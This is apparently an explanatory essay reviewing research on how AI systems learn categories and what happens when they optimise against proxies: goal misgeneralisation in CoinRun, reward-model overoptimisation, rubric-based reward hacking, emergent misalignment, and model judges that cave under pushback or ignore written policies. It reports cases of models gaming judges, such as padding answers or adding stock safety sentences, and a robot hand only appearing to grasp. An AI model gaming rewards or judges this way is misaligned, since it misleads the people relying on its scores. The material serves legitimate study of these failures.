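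In the second experiment, the program earned a reward for opening chests, each of which used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. Test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, and the program still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. The rewards did contain evidence about the intended goal, since picking up a key had never earned anything by itself, but the program learned a rule that was good enough for the training mazes.

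### When the labels reward the wrong rule

ImageNet's labels have quirks that a classifier can learn. To build the collection, its makers searched the internet for each kind of object and asked people only whether that object was in the picture. A photograph found by searching for desktop computers got the label "desktop computer", even if it showed a monitor, a keyboard and a desk just as clearly.

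Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020), in *Are we done with ImageNet?*, relabelled the 50,000 photographs used to test classifiers. They used existing classifiers to propose labels, and kept the old label where all the classifiers agreed with it. For the other 24,889 photographs, five people judged each proposed label, seeing up to eight labels at a time. A classifier's answer then counted as correct if it matched any label the researchers had kept.

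Each extra point of accuracy on the old labels went with 0.86 extra points on the new ones among the less accurate half of the classifiers tested, but only 0.51 among the more accurate half. Part of the decline might come from scores approaching their ceiling, but the results for pictures of desktop computers are harder to explain that way. A classifier that recognised everything in those pictures and named one correct object at random would match the old label about 30% of the time. Two of the best classifiers matched it 71% of the time, so they must have learned which of several correct answers ImageNet tended to record.

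That might be reasonable if the old label always named the most prominent object, but *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that it often doesn't. Seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 photographs for the study. This filled a gap in the earlier work, which can miss errors where no classifier proposed the right answer, as *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) points out. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the photographs showed more than one of the 1,000 kinds of object, and 3.8% showed none.

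They then rescored current models. The table compares EVA-02, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's labels, with GPT-5.4, a general OpenAI model that handles text and pictures. The last two rows cover photographs with a single correct label.

| Accuracy (%) | EVA-02 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Old labels | 91.3 | 72.5 |
| New labels | 91.4 | 77.6 |
| New labels, where the old label was right | 96.9 | 80.9 |
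| New labels, where the old label was wrong | 35.6 | 46.1 |

EVA-02 is far ahead where the old labels were right and well behind where they were wrong, as expected if it learned ImageNet's mistakes along with its categories during training. The comparison is imperfect because the annotators could see suggestions from models, and in a later round these came from general models like GPT-5.4. This may have biased some of the new labels towards such models' answers.

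Volkov and colleagues had expected to write reliable guidelines in advance, but while relabelling they had to keep revising the definitions to handle new cases, such as whether a toy gun is a gun. This resembles the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues saw in people grading model outputs.

ImageNet differs from CoinRun because its labels contained evidence for the wrong rule, which more labels from the same process would only have strengthened.

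### Pretraining and the intended rule

There is also evidence that models learn the intended rule more often if they are trained on a large body of general material (pretraining) before they are trained on a smaller, specific set of examples (fine-tuning).

Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built 20 tasks whose labels fit both a grammatical rule and a superficial one. In one task, every sentence labelled "yes" had a main verb ending in "-ing" and had "the" somewhere before "a". No sentence labelled "no" had either feature. Since the labels didn't show which feature mattered, the models' answers on test sentences with only one of the features depended on their inductive bias.

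The researchers compared versions of RoBERTa, a language model, pretrained on different amounts of text. Versions pretrained on between 1 million and 1 billion words mostly followed the superficial rule. Only the version pretrained on about 30 billion words often followed the grammatical rule, and even that version followed the superficial one much of the time. In separate tests with unambiguous labels, however, most of the models could learn the grammatical features well. Detecting these features therefore took much less pretraining than favouring them when the labels were ambiguous.

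Models pretrained on more text also needed fewer informative examples. Warstadt and colleagues replaced up to 1% of the training sentences with ones that fit only the grammatical rule. The model pretrained on a billion words switched to that rule when these sentences made up between 0.1% and 0.3% of the set. Those pretrained on 10 million or 100 million words needed between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on only a million never fully switched. If harm classifiers behave similarly, the company would need fewer labelled polite threats if it started with a model pretrained on more text.

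Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022), in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*, compared models with people. A sentence such as "The duck is in the canyon" mentions both an animal and an outdoor location, and the label might depend on either. People and models went through up to twenty sentences, guessing each label before seeing the answer. Later sentences separated the two features, so the intended rule could be worked out. The best model, a large one trained on human feedback, did significantly better than the people. Large models without that training and smaller models with it did much worse. Even the best model took longer to find the rule than an ideal reasoner would have.

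People did have one advantage over the models. In another test, they saw only two labelled sentences, which left the rule open, and the instructions did not name the feature. When the feature was whether a sentence contained a negation, people still got every answer right, while the models did not. People apparently find a "not" so noticeable that they assume the rule must be about it. A shared bias of this kind lets people teach each other categories with very few examples, and a model that lacks it will need more.

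The experiments used simple sentences made from templates, and features like "mentions an animal" are much easier to name than harm. The models are also several generations old, so the results are a poor guide to the limits of current ones. They do show that a model's preference between equally good rules can move towards the human one.

In pictures, the benefit is partial. D'Amour and colleagues repeated their experiment with 30 copies of a larger classifier pretrained on 300 million images. On photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, two copies disagreed 25% of the time on average, compared with 51% for the smaller classifier. But on pictures with reduced contrast, the larger classifier's accuracy varied more from copy to copy than the smaller one's did. Volkov and colleagues found that toys, drawings and other imitations lowered the accuracy of general models by only 1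 to 2 points, compared with 4 to 10 for classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels. EVA-02 still identified more of these imitations correctly than GPT-5.4 did.

Large pretrained models still use shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about pictures, using 124 patterns in which a cue that usually accompanies the right answer is misleading. Even the best models of the time frequently relied on the misleading cue. The test contains only such patterns, so it can't measure how often they cause errors in ordinary use.

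Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, added misleading patterns to the data used to fine-tune language models. They compared patterns present 10% of the time with patterns present 90% of the time, on tasks such as mathematics and answering questions about a document. The 90% patterns often but not always made the models worse, and none of the three training methods was best in every case. Even the 90% patterns had exceptions, so the data contained some evidence against them.

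### From narrow examples to broad behaviour

A pretrained model can also extend its examples much further than anyone intended. Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly on unrelated questions too, which researchers call emergent misalignment. These examples are demonstrations of how to respond, not judgements about whether an item belongs to a category, so the results can't show directly how a classifier would extend "harmful". But demonstrations can be ambiguous in a similar way to judgements. If someone fine-tunes a model only on reckless answers to questions about investing, "be reckless about investments" and "be reckless" both fit the examples, so the data can't show which was meant.

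Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the bad behaviour spread widely but affected some questions much more than others. They varied the course of training to look for a model that fit the narrow examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong case of one. This suggests that the broad rule is not just an accident of the random seed, though it doesn't prove that no such model exists.

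By recording the models' internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning, Zhang and colleagues could also predict how well aligned a model's answers to particular questions would be afterwards. So how a model extends the examples seems to depend partly on what it learned in pretraining. Pretraining helped RoBERTa to prefer grammar over the position of "the", but it can also favour an extension that nobody wanted. Such an extension can still be reasonable, since a person who read a thousand reckless answers about investing might also conclude that their author was reckless in general.

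## Experiments that optimise against a model of human judgement

In other experiments, researchers push language models towards increasingly high scores from a model of human judgement and measure how this affects quality. The company's reply program also searches for high scores.

### From comparisons to a score

Developers of language models usually show a judge two replies to the same prompt and ask which is better, instead of asking for a mark out of ten. A reward model learns from these choices to give every reply a single number. If replies A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the standard formula, called the Bradley–Terry model, puts the chance that a judge prefers A at

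P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two outputs have equal scores, the predicted chance that a judge prefers either one is 50%. If one output scores 2 points higher, the predicted chance that the judge prefers it is 88%. Only the difference between scores affects these predictions. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the judges' recorded choices as probable as possible.

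Any feature that helps predict the choices can affect the score. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to replies that contained an apology.

Developers commonly use the score in two ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model drafts n replies and a program keeps the one with the highest score, as the company's reply program does. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. The reward model learned from replies that the language model wrote before this training, so developers often subtract from the score a penalty that grows as the language model moves away from its starting point. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the penalty is meant to prevent extreme over-optimisation.

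The usual measure of this movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is the average, over the replies the new model writes, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new model's probability of writing the reply to the starting model's. It is zero if nothing has changed. If the new model writes only replies that used to make up a tenth of the output, in their old proportions, each is ten times as likely as before and the divergence is log 10, or 2.3. For best-of-n selection, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.4 when n is 10.

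### A gold model in place of people

Checking whether a higher score still means a better reply requires judging the optimised replies again at many levels of optimisation. Using people for this is expensive, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a fixed "gold" reward model instead.

The gold model had 6 billion parameters (adjustable settings) and had been trained on human comparisons. A smaller language model wrote pairs of replies, and the reply with the higher gold score counted as the better one. Gao and colleagues produced 100,000 such comparisons and kept a tenth of them for testing. They trained proxy reward models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest, optimised replies against each proxy, and scored the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

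They measured optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence. If R is the average gain in gold score over the starting model, the curves that fitted best were

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

In both formulas, α describes how fast quality improves at first, and β describes how strongly the gains then turn into losses. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They acknowledge that the other formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope grows without limit as d approaches zero.

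Suppose that for the company's reply program α is 1 and β is 0.25, with quality measured in standard deviations. These are invented values, but they show the shape of the curve:

| Drafts per question (n) | d | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 0.74 |
| 147 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 60,000 | 3.2 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.0 | 0 |

The company gets about three quarters of the maximum gain with six drafts and all of it with about 147. With 24 million drafts, the gain would be gone. The gain always returns to zero at twice the peak distance in this formula, and at about 2.7 times the peak distance in the one for reinforcement learning.

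Larger proxies had a smaller β. Halving β to 0.125 in the invented case would double the height of the peak and move it to d = 4, so the company could search through millions of drafts before quality fell. More comparisons also helped, but proxies of every size did little better than chance with fewer than about 2,000. A larger language model started from better replies and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tried only two sizes of language model, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence for proxies.

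At a given KL divergence, the KL penalty raised the proxy score but not the gold score, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that other training settings might change this. KL divergence also doesn't allow a fair comparison between reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection. Reinforcement learning needed a much larger KL divergence to reach the same quality, but its peak was slightly higher.

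The experiment's main limit is that a gold model stands in for people, so the results leave out any mistakes in people's own judgements. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. If a gold model had scored that trick highly, the experiment would have counted it as a success. The proxies also had the same basic design as the gold model. If they shared some of its errors, the gap between a proxy's scores and real people's judgements would be wider than the measured gap.

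### How a familiar proxy can mislead

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to the extremal kind of Goodhart effect, in which replies are unlike those in the proxy's training data. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues found in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that true reward can also fall where nothing is unfamiliar. They used small simulated worlds, such as grids in which a program moves from square to square and collects rewards. For each world, they drew a true reward at random and mixed it with a second random reward to make proxies of varying quality. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as they optimised the proxy harder.

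Their explanation is geometric. They describe a way of behaving by how often each action occurs in each situation. With each frequency as a coordinate, all possible ways of behaving form a solid with flat sides, and a reward is a direction of movement through it.

For example, suppose that in a field, true reward rises towards the north and the proxy rises towards the east-north-east. A walker heading east-north-east raises both until they reach a fence that runs from north-west to south-east. Following the fence south-east still raises the proxy but lowers true reward. If the proxy had risen towards the north-north-east instead, the walker would have followed the fence north-west and kept raising both.

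This explains several of the results. A proxy closer to the true reward is less likely to send the walker the wrong way, and under stronger optimisation the walker meets more fences and so has more chances to turn the wrong way. The proxy was always somewhat wrong about the direction, and it doesn't become less accurate anywhere in the field. Its error did no harm while the walker could still move in a direction that improved both rewards.

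Karwowski and colleagues also derived a rule for when to stop optimising. It requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, and it stops as soon as any true reward within that limit might start to fall. In the experiments it prevented every fall, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the kind and size of world. The true reward would usually have kept rising after the rule stopped.

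The 19.3% figure can't be carried over to language models. It depends on the worlds the researchers chose, and their proxies were random mixtures, whereas a reward model's errors come from its judges and its inductive bias.

### Newer reward models and real ratings

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for one with newer models in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, generated up to 8,192 replies to each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach.

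In their theory, the quality of replies follows a bell curve, so the best of m replies is about √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average when m is large. Since M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, the gain can grow only about as fast as √log M. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by just 40%.

For the smallest proxy, the √log M curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peak scores. A curve in log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, while curves proportional to √M or M fitted much worse. The advantage of √log M was clearer for the larger proxies. These results are good evidence that extra comparisons bring sharply diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the theory behind the curve. The theory assumes that comparisons reveal nothing about replies outside the compared pairs, but reward models are usually trained to extend the judges' choices to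 new replies.

The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, which suggests that it would also hold with careless judges. But the noise was independent from label to label and could average out, so the result doesn't cover judges who are all fooled by the same invented study.

Both experiments used a model in place of people. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used summaries, translations and stories that had each been rated by several people. They treated one person's ratings as the proxy and the average of the others' as the truth. To imitate gentle optimisation, they multiplied the weight of each item by e^(t × score) and raised t slowly from zero, so that high-scoring items counted for more and more.

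Choi and colleagues proved that, for small KL, the human gain is approximately A√KL + B·KL. In terms of Gao's d, this is Ad + Bd², which has the same shape as the best-of-n formula, with A for α and −B for β. A is √2 times the correlation between proxy and truth times the standard deviation of the truth, so it is 0.71 when the correlation is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 1. B depends on whether items with extreme proxy scores are better or worse than a straight line would predict, so two proxies with the same correlation can have different curves. When they estimated A and B from 30% of the items, the two together predicted the gains on the other 70% better than A alone.

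However, they checked the prediction only up to a KL divergence of 0.10, which is less than the 0.19 produced by choosing the better of two drafts. Their results therefore cover only the start of the curve, where a negative B means that gains are slowing, not that they will turn into losses. They also trained a language model directly on preferences. Its improvement, measured by a reward model, was about half of what the reweighting would have given at the same KL divergence.

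### Optimising against written criteria

Developers increasingly train language models against rubrics, which are lists of written criteria for each prompt. A medical rubric might give credit for stating that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A model judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This looks safer than a single learned score because anyone can read the criteria.

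In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model on medical and science questions. Another model graded its answers against rubrics to supply the reward, and this judge was weak in some runs and strong in others. A panel of three leading models that were not used in training then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. The researchers counted a credit given by the training judge as wrong only if all three panel models rejected it.

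Before training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of the medical criteria. Of the criteria it newly credited, 39% were credited wrongly near the start of training and 65% by the end. In science, the share rose from 63% to 75%. These shares aren't directly comparable with the 17% disagreement before training, which covers all criteria, not only newly credited ones. But the rise during training is what we would expect if the language model was learning to write answers that the weak judge wrongly accepts.

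The strong judge had agreed with the panel on 92% of criteria. Between 15% and 28% of its new credits were wrong, and that share did not grow. The two judges made similar kinds of mistake, though the weak one made about seven times as many. In about a third of the mistakes, a criterion had two requirements and the judge gave credit for meeting one. On a separate medical test, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving when training ended. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also reports models that learned to satisfy the judge used in training without writing better answers.

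A better judge fixes only mistakes in applying the criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues also asked strong model judges to compare answers from before and after training, with and without the rubric. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without it preferred the original model's on 78.4%.

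The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, which met more of these criteria but were less accurate, concise and relevant. It could meet some safety criteria by adding a stock sentence about consulting a doctor. The people who wrote the rubrics presumably wanted correct and readable answers too, but a language model trained on the rubrics gets little reward for qualities they omit. The judges without a rubric were also language models, and no patient or doctor compared the answers, so the 78.4% may partly reflect those models' preferences.

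### Ordinary faces and the most face-like picture

The difference between recognising a category and raising its score also matters in an argument about pictures of faces. Yudkowsky had argued that human values are fragile because leaving out just one of them could ruin the result. For instance, a future designed without regard for boredom might repeat a single perfect moment for ever. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replied that one could call human faces fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose doesn't look human. But programs that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. She compared leaving it out to a mistake a child might make when drawing a face from memory, and thought people make the same kind of mistake when they try to write down human values from memory and omit boredom. A system that learned values from many examples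 might make only small errors, and Yudkowsky's examples don't show that small errors are disastrous.

Critics of Grace's essay answered that the test should be the most face-like picture possible, the one that a program for recognising faces scores highest, and they expected it to look grotesque. Her defenders objected that image generators don't work by maximising such a score, and that making them more powerful only makes the faces more realistic.

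Both descriptions are right. A generator that has learned from photographs produces pictures roughly as often as they would occur among real faces. By the rules of probability,

P(picture | face) ∝ P(face | picture) × P(picture).

A classifier estimates the first factor on the right, and the second is how common the picture is. Suppose an ordinary portrait gets a classifier score of 0.99 and a distorted tangle of eyes gets 0.9999. The scores are almost equal, but the portrait is enormously more common, so the generator produces portraits. A search for the highest score uses only the first factor, so it picks the tangle. For the same reason, adjusting a picture to raise its "dog" score produces a swirl of snouts.

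"The most face-like picture" can mean either the most typical one or the highest-scoring one. One participant set a face generator's random input to its most probable value and got a normal face. That face was the most typical according to the generator's probabilities, but the critics meant the highest-scoring one.

A system can also work between ordinary sampling and pure maximisation by raising the classifier's factor to a power w. Setting w to 1 gives ordinary sampling, and increasing it brings the system closer to pure maximisation. Choi and colleagues' reweighting by e^(t × score) has the same form, with the logarithm of the classifier's factor as the score and w as t. How far a system can safely raise w depends on how reliable the score is on the pictures it starts to favour.

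Much of the disagreement was about which use matters for powerful AI. The critics argued that someone who wants an excellent essay has no use for a typical one, so a system meant to do better than people must search for high scores. Grace's defenders replied that it could sample from the distribution of good essays. This keeps the essays realistic but still requires a judgement of which ones are good, and the result depends more on that judgement as the standard gets stricter. Best-of-n selection is a simple version of their proposal. In Gao's experiment, increasing the selection pressure improved quality over a long range before it began to reduce it.

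Whether the critics' prediction holds also depends on the classifier. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) adjusted existing pictures to raise the classifier's score for another category. The classifier had been trained to resist small, deliberate changes to a picture, and the results did resemble the new category. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) got varied, recognisable pictures by optimising against three image-recognition models at once. It also added instructions that steered the search away from faults people had already identified in bad results, such as stray text and several pictures stacked on top of one another.

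## Experiments on language models that label and judge

The company could replace most of its human judges with a language model. The company would define "harmful", then give the model that definition with each post and ask for a label. A definition is easier to read, check and change than 50,000 examples. But the model was trained on many arguments about harm, and it may apply the concept it learned from them instead of the company's definition.

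### Fit between a concept and a definition

Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, measured how much this earlier concept matters. They had nine language models label tweets, news comments, forum posts and game chat that people had already marked as toxic, hateful or offensive. Each collection had its own definition. Some counted only attacks on groups such as races or religions, while others counted any disruptive behaviour.

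The researchers also asked each model to explain what makes content toxic. They used software to convert the explanation and the collection's definition into lists of numbers and measure how similar they were. Models whose explanations were closer to the definition labelled more accurately when they saw only the category's name. Across 54 combinations of model and collection, the correlation was 0.41 after adjusting for the difficulty of each collection, so similarity accounted for about 17% of the remaining variation in accuracy. Models that were better at reproducing text from the collection, a sign that they had memorised the posts, were not more accurate.

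Supplying the definition raised average accuracy slightly, from 80.3% to 82.0%, and the correlation with fit fell to 0.25, which could be due to chance (p = 0.085). Different prompts corrected about 35% of the labels that models got wrong from the name alone, but only 21% of those on which the model had reported over 90% confidence. The counts imply that some of these prompts contained wrong definitions, so 35% may understate what good instructions can do. Even so, a separate test that added examples, then the right definition, then a request to reconsider had corrected only 18.7% of the errors by the last step.

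"Wrong" here means different from the human label, and the people who labelled the collections may not have followed the written definitions either. In some of the persistent errors, the model may have applied the definition correctly when the human judge did not.

Casanova and colleagues then gave the models definitions from other collections. With narrow definitions of hate speech, the models flagged too few posts, by 7 to 12 percentage points. With the broadest definitions they flagged too many, by 9 to 13 points, so the definitions did affect their labels. Their average reported confidence stayed between 85% and 91%, compared with 88% for the right definition, so a company could not tell from it that it had pasted in the wrong policy.

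The damage from borrowed definitions varied widely. One did slightly better on average than the right definitions, but accuracy on comments from the Fox News website ranged from 61.6% to 78.4% depending on which definition the models received.

### Policies that contradict the model

A model given a new definition can change some of its labels but fewer than the definition requires. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested this by asking 13 model judges whether requests to a chatbot were safe under policies whose correct labels they knew. One altered policy counted every mention of self-harm as safe and every mention of sexual content as unsafe. Another counted any mention of a sensitive topic as unsafe, even in a question about where to find help.

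The altered policies should have changed over 15% of the verdicts on requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, but the judges changed about 5%. Leaving out the ordinary safety policy made almost no difference to accuracy, presumably because the policy matched what the models had already learned. High agreement with human labels under an ordinary policy is therefore poor evidence that a model judge is using the policy.

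Difficulty understanding the altered policies was not the main reason the judges changed too few verdicts. Alloula and colleagues kept the content of the policies but removed every reference to safety, and asked the judges to sort requests into class A and class B. The judges then changed more than twice as many verdicts, though still fewer than they should have. Most judges also did very well with an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe. The word "unsafe" seems to make the judges apply a standard that the written policy only partly replaces.

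If the company decided to allow a nurse's blunt advice on safer injecting, a model judge could read the policy permitting it and still mark much of that advice harmful. Casanova's models changed between 9% and 23% of their labels when given a borrowed definition. The study did not measure how many labels each definition should have changed, so these figures don't show whether the models were more flexible.

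Model judges did better with new facts. For requests containing slang or events from after July 2025, a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, by 0.06 from 0.57. Explaining regional terms, which most of the models probably knew already, gave no consistent benefit. The company can add a glossary to the prompt if its users adopt new slang, but it can't assume that adding a new standard will work as well.

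Model judges can also change verdicts when they shouldn't. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four judges on policies reworded without a change of meaning. Some verdicts flipped, on largely different items for each judge. A majority vote could cancel many of those flips, but it is less effective against mistakes the judges share. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that judges' errors remained linked even when the panel included models from different families.

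### Earlier verdicts in the same conversation

Putting many posts through one conversation is cheaper than opening a new one for each, but the model then sees the earlier verdicts. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) tested whether seeing them changes the next verdict. Twelve models answered yes-or-no questions about 63 items, judging whether code was ready for use, a comment was appropriate, or a meal was healthy. Each item appeared either alone or after 5 to 50 questions and answers that Temkit had written into the conversation. These earlier answers were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split.

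The earlier answers shifted the models' later answers by about five percentage points on average. The shift was 13.5 points on items where a model already gave varying answers when asked repeatedly in fresh conversations, and 4.1 points on items where it always gave the same answer. Five earlier answers had about as much effect as fifty.

Temkit concludes that verdicts drift towards the more common answer in the history, and that a history of mostly "no" shifts them about one and a half times as much as a history of mostly "yes". The direction of the effect is less certain than that. By the paper's formula, a negative score means that a model moved away from the more common answer, but the discussion mostly treats it as a move towards "no". In a follow-up on code review, two models became more likely to say "yes" after both kinds of history. Evenly split histories also shifted the answers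 nearly as much as histories of mostly "no", so part of the effect may come from having any history at all. The size is uncertain too, because about 7% of the responses could not be read as a clear yes or no, and the effect nearly disappears under the most unfavourable assumption about them.

Temkit interprets the results as showing that models do the opposite of people. The students Levari tested widened "blue" when blue dots became rare and narrowed it when they became common. A model that had just called nine comments in ten inappropriate would call more of the doubtful ones inappropriate too. But if the formula is applied as printed, models moved towards "yes" after both kinds of history, and moved further when the earlier answers were mostly "no". That looks more like the students, who gave the rare answer more readily.

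The designs also differ too much for a direct comparison. The students gave their own answers and shifted over hundreds of dots, while the models read answers that someone else had supplied and shifted within five. Temkit's histories changed both the mix of items and the mix of answers, so it's unclear which one caused the shift. In both experiments, though, judgements of doubtful items shifted more than judgements of clear ones.

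### Verdicts under pushback

Users whose posts the company removes will sometimes appeal, and may ask a language model to write the appeal. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study by researchers at Meta, measured how nine model judges respond when challenged. The 14 tasks included deciding whether a statement was toxic and whether an AI had written a passage. The researchers chose borderline items.

Repeating the question or altering an irrelevant detail, such as the order of two arguments, changed 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Falsely claiming for ten turns that three independent reviewers disagreed changed 25% to 71% of yes-or-no verdicts, depending on the task. When another language model argued against the verdict and adapted to the replies, 64% to 79% of yes-or-no verdicts changed. On tasks with a five-point scale, the same treatment moved 62% to 91% of ratings by at least two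 points. Part of the effect of scripted challenges came from choosing hard items. On an ordinary sample from one safety collection, the share of verdicts these challenges changed was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, though the arguing model still changed about 70%.

A judge's consistency when asked twice was a poor predictor of whether it would keep its verdicts when challenged. Claude 4.6 Opus changed only 2% of its verdicts in the tests without a challenge, the lowest rate of the nine judges, but 44% under sustained pressure. Disagreement among the judges before any challenge was a better predictor, because the items they disagreed on tended to be the ones on which verdicts later changed.

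Between 56% and 63% of the changes under scripted pressure were away from the correct label, as were 70% of those under adaptive argument. *Jagged Judges* attributes this to judges' tendency to give in. But with only two labels, a judge that starts out right can only change to the wrong one. If a judge was right on 65% of the items and changed its verdicts at random, 65% of the changes would be from right to wrong. The scripted figures therefore don't show that the challenges specifically favoured wrong answers, because challenges that carry no information about the correct label could produce the same figures.

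The company would want a judge to change its verdict when an appeal adds relevant information, such as the meaning of a slang term or the rest of a thread. The scripted challenges included no such information. Nobody gave people the same test, so the experiment can't show whether human moderators would resist the challenges better.

### Choosing between research proposals

So far the definition could be written down. But when experienced researchers judge which of two projects is more promising, they may find it hard to state a rule that produces their choices. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether language models can predict such choices in AI safety research.

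Ten researchers judged 135 proposals that a language model had written in response to questions about safety. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals. For each pair of proposals, one researcher had reported strong confidence after the discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the label.

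Researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion agreed with the labels an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, too wide to rank the models precisely. Still, Fable 5 does seem to agree with the labels less often than the researchers do. The 77% figure is an estimate because often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared one score from each of two researchers. On the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%.

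Fable 5 did worst on pairs whose two proposals answered the same question. It matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall match rate was 60%, so it must have matched only about a quarter of the labels on the other 18 pairs. Guessing would have matched half, so Fable 5 was probably following a rule that often gave the wrong answer on those pairs.

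Baig and colleagues found that the models probably failed because they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its question. The instructions told both the researchers and the models not to focus on this. Hiding the question improved the models' accuracy on those 18 pairs by 17 points. The sample is tiny, but the failure resembles that of the safety judges, which kept applying much of the old standard after reading a changed policy.

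Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models and not others. Models that had seen the examples often relied on crude clues, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. A model that does this well could score highly on the test by predicting the judgements of the people who made the labels, without being any better at assessing research.

### What agreement with experts measures

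Before discussion, the researchers agreed on 53% of preferences, barely above chance. Discussion alone did not help, and researchers from different discussion pairs agreed on 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only for preferences held with strong confidence after discussion. For proposals that answered the same question, also requiring a gap of two points raised agreement to 83%, though on few pairs.

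A small calculation shows what such figures would mean if one proposal in each pair really were better. Suppose each researcher picks the better one with probability q, independently of the others. Two researchers then agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)².

Agreement of 77% implies that q, the chance that a label picks the better proposal, is about 0.87. A model that always picked the better proposal would then match 87% of the labels, and a model that matched 60% of them would be picking the better proposal about 64% of the time. If agreement is 53%, q is only 0.62, so even a perfect model would match just 62% of the labels and look mediocre.

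The calculation no longer holds if researchers share a mistaken belief. If most of them overrate a fashionable technique, for example, they will agree with one another more often, and a model that judges the technique correctly will score lower for doing so.

Recordings of the discussions show that people disagreed for several reasons. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one did not know about relevant earlier work. More care or time would probably have resolved many of these. The first round allowed 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, and a reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* doubted that either people or models had the resources to form a considered opinion. In another 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new situations. Running the experiment could settle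 some of these disagreements.

A further 21% of disagreements were about how much weight to give a project's importance, novelty and chance of success. Two researchers can read a proposal with equal care, make the same predictions and still rank it differently, and no experiment will show which of them is right. In those cases, a model's agreement with the label measures how closely its weighting matches that of the researcher who supplied the label.

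In *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) used 80 comparisons between possible directions for future work, drawn from 19 machine-learning papers, and recorded whether a model chose the direction that the source paper's authors had proposed. They treated that proposal as a preference, not as the correct answer, so when a model chose the alternative, they distinguished a reliable preference from an unstable choice. An accuracy score would count both as errors, but only a reliable preference shows a different taste. Several models shared some of the preferences that differed from the authors', so agreement among model judges may reflect shared taste rather than independent confirmation.

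The filtering that made TASTE's labels more reliable also removed most of the hard choices. A model that matched all 92 labels would have shown that it can recognise large differences in quality that a researcher felt sure about. A laboratory deciding what to fund also has to choose between proposals on which its experts are unsure or split, and the test provides hardly any evidence of how well a model would judge those.

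## Evidence from systems in use

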